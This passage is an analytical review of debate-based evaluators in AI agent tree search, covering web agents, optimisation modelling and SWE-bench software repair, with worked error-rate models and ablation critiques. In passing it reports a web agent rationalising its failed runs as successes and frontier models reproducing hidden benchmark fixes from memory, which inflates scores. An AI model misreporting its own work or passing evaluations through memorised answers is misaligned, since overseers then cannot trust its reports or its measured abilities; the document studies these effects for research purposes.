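The limit of five real actions also makes some tasks impossible for the agent, as Koh and colleagues point out in their tree-search paper, which used the same limit. The difficulty labels are approximate, so some tasks labeled "hard" must have shorter solutions than the annotators expected. The agent's successes on "hard" tasks presumably come mostly from these, so they are weak evidence about debate on long plans.

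### "Non-existent issues"

Yu and colleagues believe that debate encourages a more critical view of the current state, which should catch more mistakes on a long task. On an easy task, they write, the agent may try to avoid "non-existent issues". This is their interpretation of the success rates. They don't report the evaluators' scores by difficulty or give an example of a good state that scored lower because of debate.

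Web agents can abandon or undo a correct step even without a debate. In the VisualWebArena paper, Koh and colleagues describe a GPT-4V agent that had to buy the banana-themed item on a page. It put the right item in the cart and went to the checkout, then stopped because it no longer thought the item fitted the description. Another agent added a poster to a wish list, then removed it because the list didn't mention waves.

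The opposite error is also common. Prabhu and colleagues compared their web agent's verdicts on its own work with the actual outcomes and found that it often rationalized failures as successes, a tendency known as agreement bias. They added an external verifier to counter it. Judging its own finished run differs somewhat from scoring a state during a search, but an opposing debater might correct this sort of leniency, so a more critical evaluator could plausibly help as well as hurt.

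### A base-rate account

Debate could help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones even if it behaved in the same way on both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a single evaluator misses 40% of faulty states and raises false alarms on 5% of good ones. Debate cuts missed faults to 25% but raises false alarms to 12%. If p is the share of states that are faulty, m the rate of missed faults and f the rate of false alarms, then

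total error = p · m + (1 − p) · f

The table applies this to 100 states from a hard task, of which 60 are faulty, and 100 states from an easy task, of which 10 are faulty. All these numbers are invented.

| States | Evaluator | Missed faults | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 faulty, 40 good | Single | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| 60 faulty, 40 good | Debate | 15 | 4.8 | 19.8 |
| 10 faulty, 90 good | Single | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
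| 10 faulty, 90 good | Debate | 2.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 |

On the hard task, debate lowers the error rate from 26% to 19.8%. On the easy task, it raises the error rate from 8.5% to 13.3%, because there are few faults left to catch and many good states to spoil. The two evaluators are equally accurate when the faults that debate catches balance the false alarms it adds:

p × (0.40 − 0.25) = (1 − p) × (0.12 − 0.05)

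This gives p = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 32%. Debate reduces total error when more than 32% of states are faulty and increases it when fewer are.

A false alarm and a missed fault may not do equal damage. The break-even share would fall to about 19% if a false alarm did half as much damage as a missed fault, and rise to about 48% if it did twice as much. False alarms do the most damage in a search that deletes low-scoring branches.

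Researchers could test the base-rate account against Yu and colleagues' explanation by comparing debate's false-alarm rates on easy and hard tasks. If debate "over-thinks" easy tasks in particular, the rate should be higher on them. In the base-rate account, the rate can be 12% on both, and debate hurts on easy tasks only because more of their states are good.

It is less clear that the account fits ExACT. The single-evaluator agent failed on half of the easy tasks, so faults were not rare there. The search also tries up to five actions from each state, and several of them may be wrong even on a simple task. At these illustrative rates, debate would help on an easy task if more than a third of the states in its search tree were faulty, but nobody has published the actual share.

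A stricter single evaluator could also match the debate's error rates. Suppose an evaluator's suspicion scores for good states form a bell curve, and its scores for faulty states form another of the same width, centred 1.9 standard deviations higher. If it flags every state that scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average good state, it raises false alarms on 5% of good states and misses 40% of faults. Lowering the threshold to 1.175 standard deviations gives 12% false alarms and 23% missed faults, which is slightly better than the hypothetical debate.

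To show that debate is better at telling good states from bad, a comparison therefore has to find that it misses fewer faults than a single evaluator that raises the same number of false alarms. A fall in missed faults isn't enough by itself, because telling a single evaluator to mark more harshly might produce the same fall with a third of the calls.

### How a false alarm diverts the search

A tree search chooses between states by comparing their scores, so a harsh evaluator does the most damage when it gives a low score to a state that deserves a high one. In one of VisualWebArena's easy tasks, the agent must add the red product in the second row of a page to the shopping cart. Koh and colleagues' GPT-4V agents, which used no search or debate, picked a blue tablecloth from the row above, couldn't find a red version and stopped.

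Suppose a search agent has two serious options: clicking the red cloth (P = 0.6) or the blue one (P = 0.3). The selection rule is the same as before, with c = 1 and untried actions starting at zero. A sensible evaluator gives the red cloth's page 0.75 and the blue cloth's page 0.5, since the blue cloth's page might have a colour menu further down. For simplicity, every later state on a branch gets the same score as the first.

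| Scores | Visits to red | Visits to blue | Action after eight iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0.75, blue 0.50 | 8 | 0 | Click red |
| Both lowered by 0.25: red 0.50, blue 0.25 | 7 | 1 | Click red |
| False alarm: red 0.25, blue 0.50 | 3 | 5 | Click blue |

In the last row, the debater arguing against the agent might have objected that the product page doesn't confirm which row the cloth came from. The objection is true but irrelevant, because the agent has just clicked on it. If the judge marks the page down to 0.25, the search turns to the blue cloth on the fourth iteration, finds a higher score there, and stays for the remaining iterations. The blue cloth then has the most visits, so the agent clicks it for real.

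When the evaluator lowers both scores by the same amount, the red cloth keeps its lead of 0.25. A uniform shift towards pessimism doesn't change the ranking. Debate can cause harm by misranking states only if it scores some good states more harshly than competing states.

The middle row shows that pessimism also broadens the search slightly. Untried actions start at zero, so lowering the scores of visited actions makes untried ones look relatively better, and the search tries the blue cloth on the seventh iteration instead of the eleventh. A broader search might help on a hard task, where the agent's first idea is often wrong, and waste effort on an easy task, where it is often right. This effect could explain part of Yu and colleagues' results even if debate is no better at ranking states. Subtracting a constant from the single evaluator's scores would be an easy way to test this.

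### Other explanations

The prompts alone may cause over-caution. The debater arguing against the agent has no option to say that it found no fault. The other debater is just as one-sided, but the two biases may not cancel, because there is always a true objection to an unfinished task, such as that the agent hasn't yet opened the listing, checked the price or returned the link. The objection in the Toyota example, that the results include unsuitable cars, would be true of many useful search pages.

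How much harm this does depends on the judge. A good judge would distinguish a plan that is unfinished from one that is going wrong, and would discount objections that a plan is merely unfinished. But a model may lower its score a little whenever it reads a fluent objection, even if the prompt warns that the arguments may be wrong. The prompt printed in the paper also puts the negative argument first, and the paper doesn't test the reverse order. Letting the negative debater concede would show whether the obligation to object causes the harm. Giving the judge only one argument at a time would show how far each one moves the score.

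Noise might also explain the difference. The debate appears to lack the averaging that makes the single evaluator's scores steadier. If its verdicts are noisier, they will sometimes misrank good and bad states at every level of difficulty. The arguments might help enough on hard tasks to outweigh these errors, but add too little on easy ones. The success rates would not distinguish failures caused by noise from those caused by over-caution.

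Finally, the pattern may be chance. The loss of three easy tasks needs explaining only if it recurs when the experiment is repeated. Over-caution is worth taking seriously mainly because there are good reasons to expect it and researchers have reported something similar elsewhere.

### Agora-Opt: debating mathematical models

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for Agora-Opt. This system turns a written description of a business problem, such as planning deliveries or mixing products at the lowest cost, into a mathematical model that optimisation software can solve. Its agents debate complete solutions rather than partial plans, so the results apply only indirectly to scoring states in a search.

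Two teams work on each problem separately, one built on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3. Each team writes a mathematical formulation, turns it into code, runs the code and repairs it if it crashes. A shared memory supplies similar past problems. If the two final values agree, the system returns the answer without a debate. If they disagree, or if one team has no working solution, each team reads both solutions, looks for mistakes and submits a revised version, for up to three rounds. The debate stops when the values agree. If they never do, the system picks the solution that changed less in the last round, without using a judge.

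One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how a debate can unsettle a correct answer. The problem is to mix two brands of paint at the lowest cost. The GPT-4o team assumed that a buyer must purchase whole cans and got $78.00. The DeepSeek team allowed fractions of a can and got $68.06. After reading each other's work, the GPT-4o team gave up its correct assumption for the lower cost, while the DeepSeek team adopted whole cans. In the second round they switched back. They didn't agree on whole cans and $78.00 until the third round.

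Lin and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds from zero to three. These are the figures they give in their discussion of the results:

| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy as rounds increase |
|---|---|---|
| MAMO ComplexLP | 111 | 54.1% with no rounds, 79.3% after one |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 71.0% after one round, 74.0% after three |
| NL4Opt | 213 | 93.4% after two rounds, 92.5% after three |

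Accuracy on IndustryOR, a collection of realistic industrial problems, improved steadily up to the third round. On NL4Opt, which consists of simpler word problems, accuracy fell slightly in the third round. Accuracy also fluctuated or fell in later rounds on MAMO EasyLP, another simple collection. Lin and colleagues suggest that further discussion of a simple problem can introduce false corrections to a correct solution.

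Most of the 25.2-point jump on ComplexLP probably comes from something other than debate. The starting figure of 54.1% is what GPT-4o scores alone, without the team structure or the memory. Elsewhere in the paper, the GPT-4o team scores 79.3% with memory and no debate, and the DeepSeek team scores 78.4%. The full system reaches 81.1%, so debate adds about two problems out of 111 over the better team. On IndustryOR, it adds three out of 100 over the DeepSeek team, which scores 71.0% without debate.

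The losses are just as small, and the drop on NL4Opt is two problems out of 213. Lin and colleagues cite a survey that found errors in at least 26.4% of the original NL4Opt problems. They checked and cleaned the ones they used, but accuracy is above 90%, so even a couple of remaining mistakes in the answer key would matter.

Difficulty doesn't explain all of the pattern either. Lin and colleagues list OPT-Principled among the simpler benchmarks, on which later rounds of debate hurt, although they built it to be difficult and GPT-4o alone solves only 16% of it.

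In a second experiment, which gives a cleaner comparison, Lin and colleagues applied the same debate to two smaller models trained for this kind of work, ORLM and the much stronger StepORLM. Compared with StepORLM alone, the debate raised accuracy from 40% to 53% on IndustryOR and from 21% to 32% on OPT-Principled. It lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 96.7% on NL4Opt and from 97.2% to 96.7% on EasyLP, and it solved one fewer problem on ComplexLP, a harder collection. The gain of 13 problems on IndustryOR is about 1.9 standard errors even if the runs are treated as independent, so it is much better supported than any of the losses.

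The losses on the simple collections are about what a ceiling effect would produce. StepORLM alone solves 208 of the 213 NL4Opt problems, so debate could correct at most five answers but could spoil 208. ORLM gets 56 of the problems wrong, so StepORLM debated a model that had the wrong answer on about a quarter of them. The net loss of two problems suggests that StepORLM nearly always kept its answer or persuaded ORLM to change. The base-rate explanation applies here too, with wrong answers in place of faulty states.

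Lin and colleagues also replaced the debate with a judge that chose between the two teams' finished solutions. On OPT-Principled, exactly one team was right on 30% of the problems. Out of every 30 of these problems, DeepSeek-V3 as the judge picked the correct solution in 16, and a judge trained for optimisation problems did so in 23. Always choosing the DeepSeek team's solution would have been right in 24, and the debate ended with the right answer in 26. The debate also solved 8% of all the problems after both teams had started with wrong answers, which a judge can't do because it can only choose between the two wrong solutions.

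The untrained judge's poor result is relevant to ExACT, which depends on a verdict from GPT-4o. But the untrained judge had no arguments to read, and arguments might have helped. Agora-Opt's teams could also run their revised code and see what changed, whereas an objection to a half-finished web task is harder to check. A partial plan also has no final value that two teams can compare before deciding whether to debate.

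### Measuring over-caution directly

Neither ExACT nor Agora-Opt measures false alarms. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, September 2025) came closer with a simpler system. One critic flags unnecessary or missing actions in a household plan, and a planner revises the plan. This repeats until the critic flags nothing more, for at most five rounds. The system isn't a debate, because it has no opposing side, and it checks complete plans rather than partial ones.

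The plans come from TEACh, a collection of recordings in which people control a simulated household robot. The recordings contain many mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. Hariharan and colleagues used 100 of them, containing 1,408 actions, and labelled the faulty actions by hand so that they could report the critic's recall and precision. Recall is the share of faulty actions that the critic flags, and precision is the share of flagged actions that are faulty.

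Recall and precision together give the number of false alarms for every 100 faulty actions, which is easier to compare. GPT o4-mini, for example, had a recall of 80% and a precision of 93% in a single pass, so for every 100 faulty actions it caught 80 and mistakenly flagged about six good actions. The ranges for repeated rounds cover the four planners that Hariharan and colleagues paired with each critic.

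| Critic | Missed faults, one pass | False alarms, one pass | Missed faults, repeated rounds | False alarms, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 20 | 6 | 10–15 | 8–23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 0 | 32–38 | 0–1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26 | 8 | 11–16 | 1–4 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 26 | 13 | 19–25 | 6–9 |

With GPT o4-mini, repeated criticism caught more faults but also raised more false alarms, which is the trade-off Yu and colleagues suspect in debate. With the least favourable planner, it raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms, so more criticism doesn't always make a model more over-cautious. DeepSeek-R1 flagged almost nothing by mistake but missed about a third of the faults, and further rounds didn't help. These differences between models are large enough that a result for GPT-4o may be a poor guide to debate between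 other models.

The false alarms also have identifiable causes. In one plan for setting a table, the robot picks up a plate, puts it on the table, then picks up and places another. The critic flagged the second pick-up as redundant because it had only a list of actions, without images, and the list called both objects "Plate". Better evidence would probably fix this, but a second critic reading the same list might make the same mistake. The critic's prompt let it approve an action and explain why, unlike the prompt for ExACT's negative debater. This may partly explain the high precision, but Hariharan and colleagues didn't test a prompt that forces an objection.

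Precision alone can't show whether a critic is over-cautious, because it depends on how many faults there are to find. The imaginary debate from the base-rate account catches 75% of faults and raises false alarms on 12% of good states. Its precision would be 90% when 60% of states are faulty, and 41% when 10% are, with no change in its behaviour. The false-alarm rate f avoids this problem. For a recall R, a precision π and a faulty share p, it is

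f = [p / (1 − p)] · R · (1 − π) / π

Hariharan and colleagues don't report the share of faulty actions, so we can't calculate f from their results. For LLaMA 4 Scout's single pass, f would be about 1.5% if a tenth of the actions were faulty and 13% if half were. Their labels also depend on judgements about which actions are necessary, which people can disagree on.

The direct test of ExACT's evaluators suggested in the previous section could measure the same two kinds of error separately for easy and hard tasks. If the true rates matched those in the illustrative model, about 150 faulty states and 250 good ones per evaluator would usually be enough to detect both differences.

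## Software repair: debate before and after the search

Yu and colleagues' web agent holds a debate at every state its search reaches. Two software-repair systems use a similar tree search but have a single model score the states, and hold their debates before or after the search. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) holds one debate after the search to choose among finished repairs. *SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) holds its debates before the search to decide where the fault is in the code and how to fix it. Both showed larger gains from debate than the web agent did. SWE-Search picked a correct repair 84% of the time with debate and 73% without it, and SWE-Debate lost 21 of its 207 successful repairs when the researchers removed the debate. Neither team tested the same number of model calls without an exchange of arguments, so some of each gain may come from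 extra sampling or from showing the model the alternatives together.

### Repairing a bug by tree search

Both systems work on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported to 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else. Antoniades and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues. Li and colleagues mainly used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues that software engineers screened for fairness.

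In SWE-Search, a state includes the current code, the parts of it the agent has read and the agent's actions so far. The agent can search the code, plan or edit. SWE-Search saves each version of the code, so it can return to any earlier state exactly, which is hard to do on a live website. The agent can also run the project's existing tests and write new ones, so the evaluator has firmer evidence than a screenshot.

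That evaluator is a single "value agent", which gives each state a score from −100 to 100 and explains it in a paragraph or two. If the search goes back to the parent state to try another action, the coding agent reads the explanation first. In one example from SymPy, a mathematics library, the coding agent edited the code, ran some tests that passed, and declared the job finished. The value agent gave this a low score because the tests seemed to leave out some cases. The search went back, and the coding agent wrote new tests, which failed, then made further edits that fixed the bug. A single evaluator raised the sort of objection that Yu and colleagues assign to a debater, and the coding agent could check it by running code.

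The search chooses the branch with the highest value of

V(s,a) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) + α · e^(−β(d−1)) − γ · √d

V(s,a) is the estimated value of the action, the N terms are visit counts as before, d is the depth in the tree, and C, α, β and γ are constants. The two depth terms favour shallow states and discourage very deep ones. Neither term varies between actions from the same state, so only the estimated value and the exploration bonus distinguish those actions.

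SWE-Search's exploration bonus looks very small. With C listed as 1.41 and a limit of 100 iterations, an action tried once gets a bonus of at most 1.41 × √(ln 100), or about 3. The other settings suggest that the formula uses raw scores, in which case the bonus can't make up for a score that is 30 points too low. In ExACT, by contrast, scores run from 0 to 1 and the bonus can exceed 1. SWE-Search also abandons a branch after several low scores in a row, so a series of mistakenly low scores can end a good line of work.

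### False alarms without a debate

At first, the value agent used one general prompt for every kind of state, and it gave low scores to clearly useful steps, such as a search that had found the right file. A search doesn't change the code, so an evaluator that looks for progress towards a fix may not count it as progress.

Antoniades and colleagues then wrote separate prompts for searching, planning, asking to see more code and editing. The criteria in the search prompt are whether the agent chose sensible search terms and whether the code it found is relevant. With this prompt, the search in their example got a high score.

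The value agent treated an unfinished repair as a failing one without an opponent to persuade it, so undue pessimism can arise without debate. ExACT's over-caution on easy tasks may have a similar cause. If so, giving its judge a description of a good search page might help more than removing the negative debater. The evidence is thin, though, because Antoniades and colleagues show one example and report a general improvement but don't count false alarms before and after the change.

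The new prompts also give the value agent reasons to score harshly. The search prompt reserves a score of 100 for code that "completely and accurately solves the problem", although a successful search normally finds the buggy code. Under the prompt for finished edits, the value agent must penalise a patch heavily if the agent hasn't added or updated tests. This is sensible advice for an engineer, as the SymPy example shows, but a patch can be correct without new tests. The same prompt requires the value agent always to consider whether a better approach exists, which is true of nearly every patch.

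The scores were still informative. In a preliminary study, most models gave higher average scores to states that led to a successful repair than to states that didn't.

### Choosing among finished patches

A search may finish with several different patches, and up to five of them go to the debate. By default, five agents debate for three rounds. Each agent gets the issue and all the patches, names the best patch and explains why. A final model call chooses a patch based on the agents' answers.

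Antoniades and colleagues describe agents that advocate different solutions, but the prompts they print don't assign any sides, so no agent has to argue that a good patch is bad. The procedure is closer to Du's, in which instances read and revise one another's answers, than to Irving and colleagues' debate between opposing sides.

The alternative to debate is to choose the patch whose trajectory has the highest average score from the value agent. When at least one patch was correct, this method chose a correct one 73% of the time, averaged over five models, and debate did so 84% of the time. Debate did better with four of the models and worse with GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o. Antoniades and colleagues don't explain the exception. A weak model may be more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one during debate, but a single exception among five models could also be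 chance.

The table shows how often each model resolved an issue. The "any of five" columns count an issue as resolved if at least one of up to five patches was correct, so they give the highest rate that any method of choosing among those patches could reach. The plain agent has almost the same tools but no tree search.

| Model | Plain agent, one run | SWE-Search, chosen patch | SWE-Search, any of five | Plain agent, any of five runs |
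|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 34.0% | Not run |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 22.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 22.3% | 21.7% |

Across the five models, the searches produced a correct patch 383 times. If the comparison between debate and the value agent covered all of these cases, the difference of 11 percentage points amounts to about 42 extra correct choices. The standard error would be about 3 points if the cases were independent. They aren't fully independent, because all five models attempted the same 300 issues, but this is still much stronger evidence than ExACT's 11 tasks.

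Those 42 choices would also be more than half of SWE-Search's total gain, since it resolved 334 issues across the five models and the plain agent resolved 260. This is a rough estimate. The success rates in the table imply that the final choice was right 87% of the time instead of 84%, and Antoniades and colleagues don't report success rates with the debate switched off. (Their headline gain of 23% is too modest, incidentally. They divided each gain by the new success rate, and dividing by the old one gives about 29%.)

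It is less clear that the arguments caused the improvement, because the debaters also compare the patches side by side, while the value agent scores them separately. Suppose two patches both fix the reported bug, but one crashes on an empty list. Scored separately, each might get 80. An evaluator that sees them together can notice this difference, and it only has to decide which patch is better.

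Averaging scores over a trajectory is also an odd way to choose a patch. A good patch loses points if the agent searched clumsily at the start, and two patches that diverge only at the last edit share nearly all of their scores. The debate makes 16 calls about the finished patches, and its agents sample their answers at a much higher temperature, which makes them more varied. A single model that read all five patches might have achieved much of the gain, and 16 separate votes might have achieved more, but Antoniades and colleagues tested neither.

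However, the debaters seem to have had less evidence than the value agent. Their prompt lists only the issue and the patches as inputs, whereas the value agent can also see test results. Seeing the candidates together doesn't guarantee a good choice either, since Agora-Opt's untrained judge also compared finished solutions and often picked the wrong one.

Over-caution should do less harm here than when scoring states, because the debate has to choose a patch. A complaint that applies to every patch, such as the lack of a test, doesn't change the ranking. An imaginary fault matters only if it makes a correct patch look worse than a wrong one. But a debate at this stage can't help when every patch is wrong, which was the case for 66% of the issues even with GPT-4o.

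Going by the last column of the table, five runs of the plain agent produced a correct patch nearly as often as the tree search did for DeepSeek and Llama. With those models, a debate over the patches from the five runs might do about as well as SWE-Search while using less compute. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, the tree search produced a correct patch noticeably more often than the five runs did.

### Debating where the fault lies

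No method of choosing patches will help if every attempt edited the wrong part of the code. Li and colleagues built SWE-Debate to address this problem. It builds on SWE-Search's code, adds several steps before the search, and uses DeepSeek-V3-0324 in every role.

The system first maps the project as a graph. Each class, function or other piece of code is a node, and the links show which pieces call, import or inherit from which others. The model picks up to five names that appear in the issue, such as a class or an error. For each name it chooses up to four related pieces of code, then follows the links from each of those for up to five steps. This produces up to 20 chains, each a route by which a fault in one place could cause the reported symptom in another. The system keeps the longest chain and the five most distinct ones.

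Several agents then assess the six chains, and each votes for the one where a change would most likely fix the problem. Five agents independently write repair plans for the chosen chain. Each agent reads the other plans, defends or changes its own, and submits a revised version. A model that Li and colleagues call the discriminator merges the revised plans into one list of edits, and the tree search starts from that list.

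Li and colleagues call the debate competitive, and the agents do start with rival plans. But the prompt for the revision round describes a "collaborative code review process" and instructs each agent to combine the best ideas from all the plans. As in SWE-Search, no agent has to find fault with a plan that looks fine.

The main example, Django-11999, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When a field has a fixed set of choices, Django adds a method that returns a readable label. For example, a shirt's `size` field might store "L", and `get_size_display()` would return "Large". According to the issue, Django 2.2 ignored developers' own versions of this method.

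An agent working alone searched for the method's implementation and found `_get_FIELD_display` in `base.py`, a natural place to look because that code produces the unwanted label. But the fault occurs earlier, when Django builds the class. The function `contribute_to_class` installs the standard method without checking whether the developer has already written one, so it overwrites the developer's version.

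In the debate, one agent argued for changing `_get_FIELD_display` and another for changing `contribute_to_class`. A change to the display method would have to work around the overwriting every time the method ran. Changing `contribute_to_class` took one extra condition, `if not hasattr(cls, method_name)`, so that it installs the standard method only if the class doesn't already have one. The debate ended in favor of this smaller change because it stops the overwriting where it happens.

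This seems a better subject for debate than the half-finished web search in ExACT. Both agents had a definite proposal, and the others could read the code to see which explanation fitted. But Li and colleagues chose the example to explain their design, and it doesn't show that the exchange was necessary. If one of five independent plans already named `contribute_to_class`, a good judge could have picked that plan without any debate. A second example, also from SymPy, involved coordinated changes to several functions, all on the chosen chain, so the chain itself may have helped more than the debate did.

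An early debate can also spread a mistake. The discriminator's prompt allows only concrete edits, not steps such as "verify" or "check", so the plan is likely to omit any doubts the agents had. The reasoning behind the plan then informs the value agent's early scores. If the debate picks the wrong function, the search starts in the wrong place, and the value agent has already read an argument for starting there.

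### What the ablations show

Every system in this table used DeepSeek-V3-0324 on SWE-bench Verified.

| System | Issues resolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Debate | 207 of 500 | 41.4% |
| SWE-Debate without debate | 186 | 37.2% |
| SWE-Debate without the edit plan | 177 | 35.4% |
| SWE-Debate without multiple chains | 157 | 31.4% |
| SWE-Search | 177 | 35.4% |
| SWE-agent | 194 | 38.8% |
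| OpenHands | 194 | 38.8% |

SWE-Debate resolved 30 more issues than SWE-Search, a difference of about two standard errors. It resolved 13 more than SWE-agent and OpenHands, two widely used agents without a tree search, a difference of less than one standard error. The "6.7% improvement" that Li and colleagues report is this smaller lead relative to the two agents' 38.8% resolution rate.

SWE-Search did worse than both of those agents and resolved only four more issues than Moatless Tools, the plain agent it extends. Some of SWE-Debate's 30-issue lead may therefore reflect how little the search helped with this model. Li and colleagues couldn't get the test environment to work, so they ran their system without tests, which are a value agent's best evidence. They also limited its search to 20 iterations, while Antoniades and colleagues allowed 100. Li and colleagues don't say whether their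 rerun of SWE-Search had the same restrictions.

The ablation is a better guide to the debate's own contribution. Without the debate, the system resolved 21 fewer issues, a drop of 4.2 percentage points. This difference would be statistically significant if the two versions' results differed on no more than about 100 of the 500 issues. That is plausible, and a much easier condition to meet than ExACT's. As in ExACT, though, the paper reports only one success rate for each configuration.

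Li and colleagues don't describe what replaced the debate. If a single agent chose the chain and wrote the plan, the ablation removed four of the five plans along with the exchange of arguments. Testing a version where the discriminator merged five independent plans without the revision round would separate the effect of having several plans from the effect of exchanging arguments.

Removing the edit plan lowered the success rate to exactly that of SWE-Search, which makes sense if the search then starts from scratch, as SWE-Search does. If so, a plan written without debate helped solve nine more issues, and debating the plan helped solve another 21.

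Removing the multiple chains caused the largest loss. That version resolved 157 issues, 20 fewer than the version with no plan. The difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, but it has a plausible explanation, since a detailed plan for the wrong part of the code can be worse than no plan. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to links between files that a single chain misses. Agents that debate a plan for the wrong chain can refine the plan, but they don't see the code they need. The debate seems to depend heavily on the quality of the alternatives it starts with.

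More material didn't always help either. On a set of 75 issues, Li and colleagues varied the maximum length of the chains and measured how often the system identified every file that needed changing. Accuracy rose to a peak of 86.7% at five steps, then fell slightly. They suggest that longer chains bring in unrelated code, which makes it harder for the agents to judge which chain matters. Each issue is worth 1.3 percentage points, though, so the decline may not mean much. The best length for repairing the code, rather than finding the files, could also be different.

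On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-Debate identified the right files for 81.7% of issues, compared with 67.0% for SWE-agent using the same model. That lead of nearly 15 points is much larger than the 2.6-point lead in successful repairs on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets contain different issues, but many repairs evidently fail after the agent has found the right file.

### How to read these scores in 2026

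A success rate of 41.4% is now very low for SWE-bench Verified. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). *SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached 73.0% with an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet, using the same kind of tree search as SWE-Debate. Its agent draws on lessons from past repairs, an approach similar to ExACT's, and does not use debate. SWE-Exp and SWE-Debate come from overlapping teams, and most of the 32-point gap between the two systems presumably comes from the model.

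The benchmark has lost much of its credibility. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that the issue didn't request. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for some tasks.

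These findings make high scores look suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust unless its maintainers publish audits of the tasks and checks for leaked solutions.

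Remembered fixes affect the comparisons within each of the two debate papers less than the absolute scores, because the same model runs with and without debate and anything it remembers helps both versions. Memory may still help the debate version more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3 may have trained on the benchmark's projects. Five agents have five chances to recall the real fix for an issue, and only one needs to recall it to bring it into the debate. Some of the apparent benefit of argument could therefore be better recall. The risk may be greatest for a project as widely discussed as Django, which supplies 231 of the 500 Verified tasks, according to a count by the software developer Simon Willison.

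Tests that reject correct patches have the opposite effect. A better plan earns no credit on a task with such a test, so the measured benefit of debate shrinks.

### One debate per issue or one per state

SWE-Search's debate takes 16 model calls per issue: 15 from five agents over three rounds, and one for the final choice. SWE-Debate's also takes 16 if five agents vote on the chains: five votes, five plans, five revisions and the merger. A debate like ExACT's takes three calls for each state the search scores, where a single evaluator might take one.

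If debating a state adds two calls, a single 16-call debate uses fewer calls than debating every state once a search scores more than eight states. In a search of 100 states, SWE-Search's limit, the two-call debates would add 200 calls, while holding the full 16-call debate at every state would take 1,600.

Calls differ in length, so these counts are only a rough guide to how much compute each method uses. The prompts for scoring a state include the agent's history and much of the code it has read, while the final debate needs only the issue, a few patches and the agents' earlier answers. Counting calls therefore probably understates the advantage of debating once.

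SWE-Search cost $576 for 300 issues with GPT-4o, or $1.92 per issue, compared with 14 cents for the plain agent. With the other four models, it cost about five times as much as the plain agent. Antoniades and colleagues don't report the debate's cost separately, but its 16 calls should be a small part of a search that can run for 100 iterations, each of which generates an action and scores a state.

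In SWE-Debate, the prompts show that the model helps choose the next piece of code at each step along each chain. With 20 chains of up to five steps, that could mean around 100 calls before the debate begins. Li and colleagues give no cost figures, but they warn that building the graph takes substantial resources for large projects. The extra calls may be worthwhile, since the multiple chains contributed more than the debate did.

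The timing of a debate also determines which mistakes it can correct. A debate before the search affects everything that follows, so a good decision avoids many wasted steps. But no code has run by then, and the plan makes no further use of the five losing chains. A debate after the search has the strongest evidence and can do the least harm, since the worst outcome is choosing a wrong patch when a right one was available.

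Only a debate during the search can catch a mistake while the search can still take another branch. Later scores can also correct one bad verdict, provided the search keeps exploring. In software repair, failing tests already reveal some of these mistakes. A shopping website has no equivalent of a failing test, so a debate about the screenshot may be the best criticism available to an evaluator.

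For software repair, debating finished patches looks like the best place to start. It takes little compute, the forced choice limits over-caution, and the gain from 73% to 84% is the largest of the three systems' gains from debate. It doesn't improve the scores of partial plans, though, and nobody has compared all three placements of debate in one agent with the same number of calls. SWE-Debate may already combine two of them, because its settings still list SWE-Search's final debate, but Li and colleagues don't report what that debate contributed.

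Any such comparison should include a longer search without debate, since Antoniades and colleagues found that all five models resolved more issues as the number of iterations increased. A debate at every state would add 200 calls to a 100-state search. Those calls would be enough for perhaps another 100 iterations, each using one call to act and one to score.

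## Panels of models that score states without debating

A panel of evaluators that score a state separately can remove errors that its members don't share. Only one model scores each state in two planning systems whose papers have "multi-agent" in their titles. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) plans with a mixed set of language models, and *MASTER* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds a search tree out of agents that all run on GPT-4. Their results are therefore weak evidence about panels, though they are good evidence that an evaluator's quality matters.

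### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three evaluators each judge 75% of states correctly, and the panel takes the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.75³ = 42.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 84.4% of the time. If all three make their errors on the same states, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

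A panel can do worse than its members. If three models each misjudge 25% of states, and every error is shared by exactly two of them, the majority is wrong on 37.5% of states.

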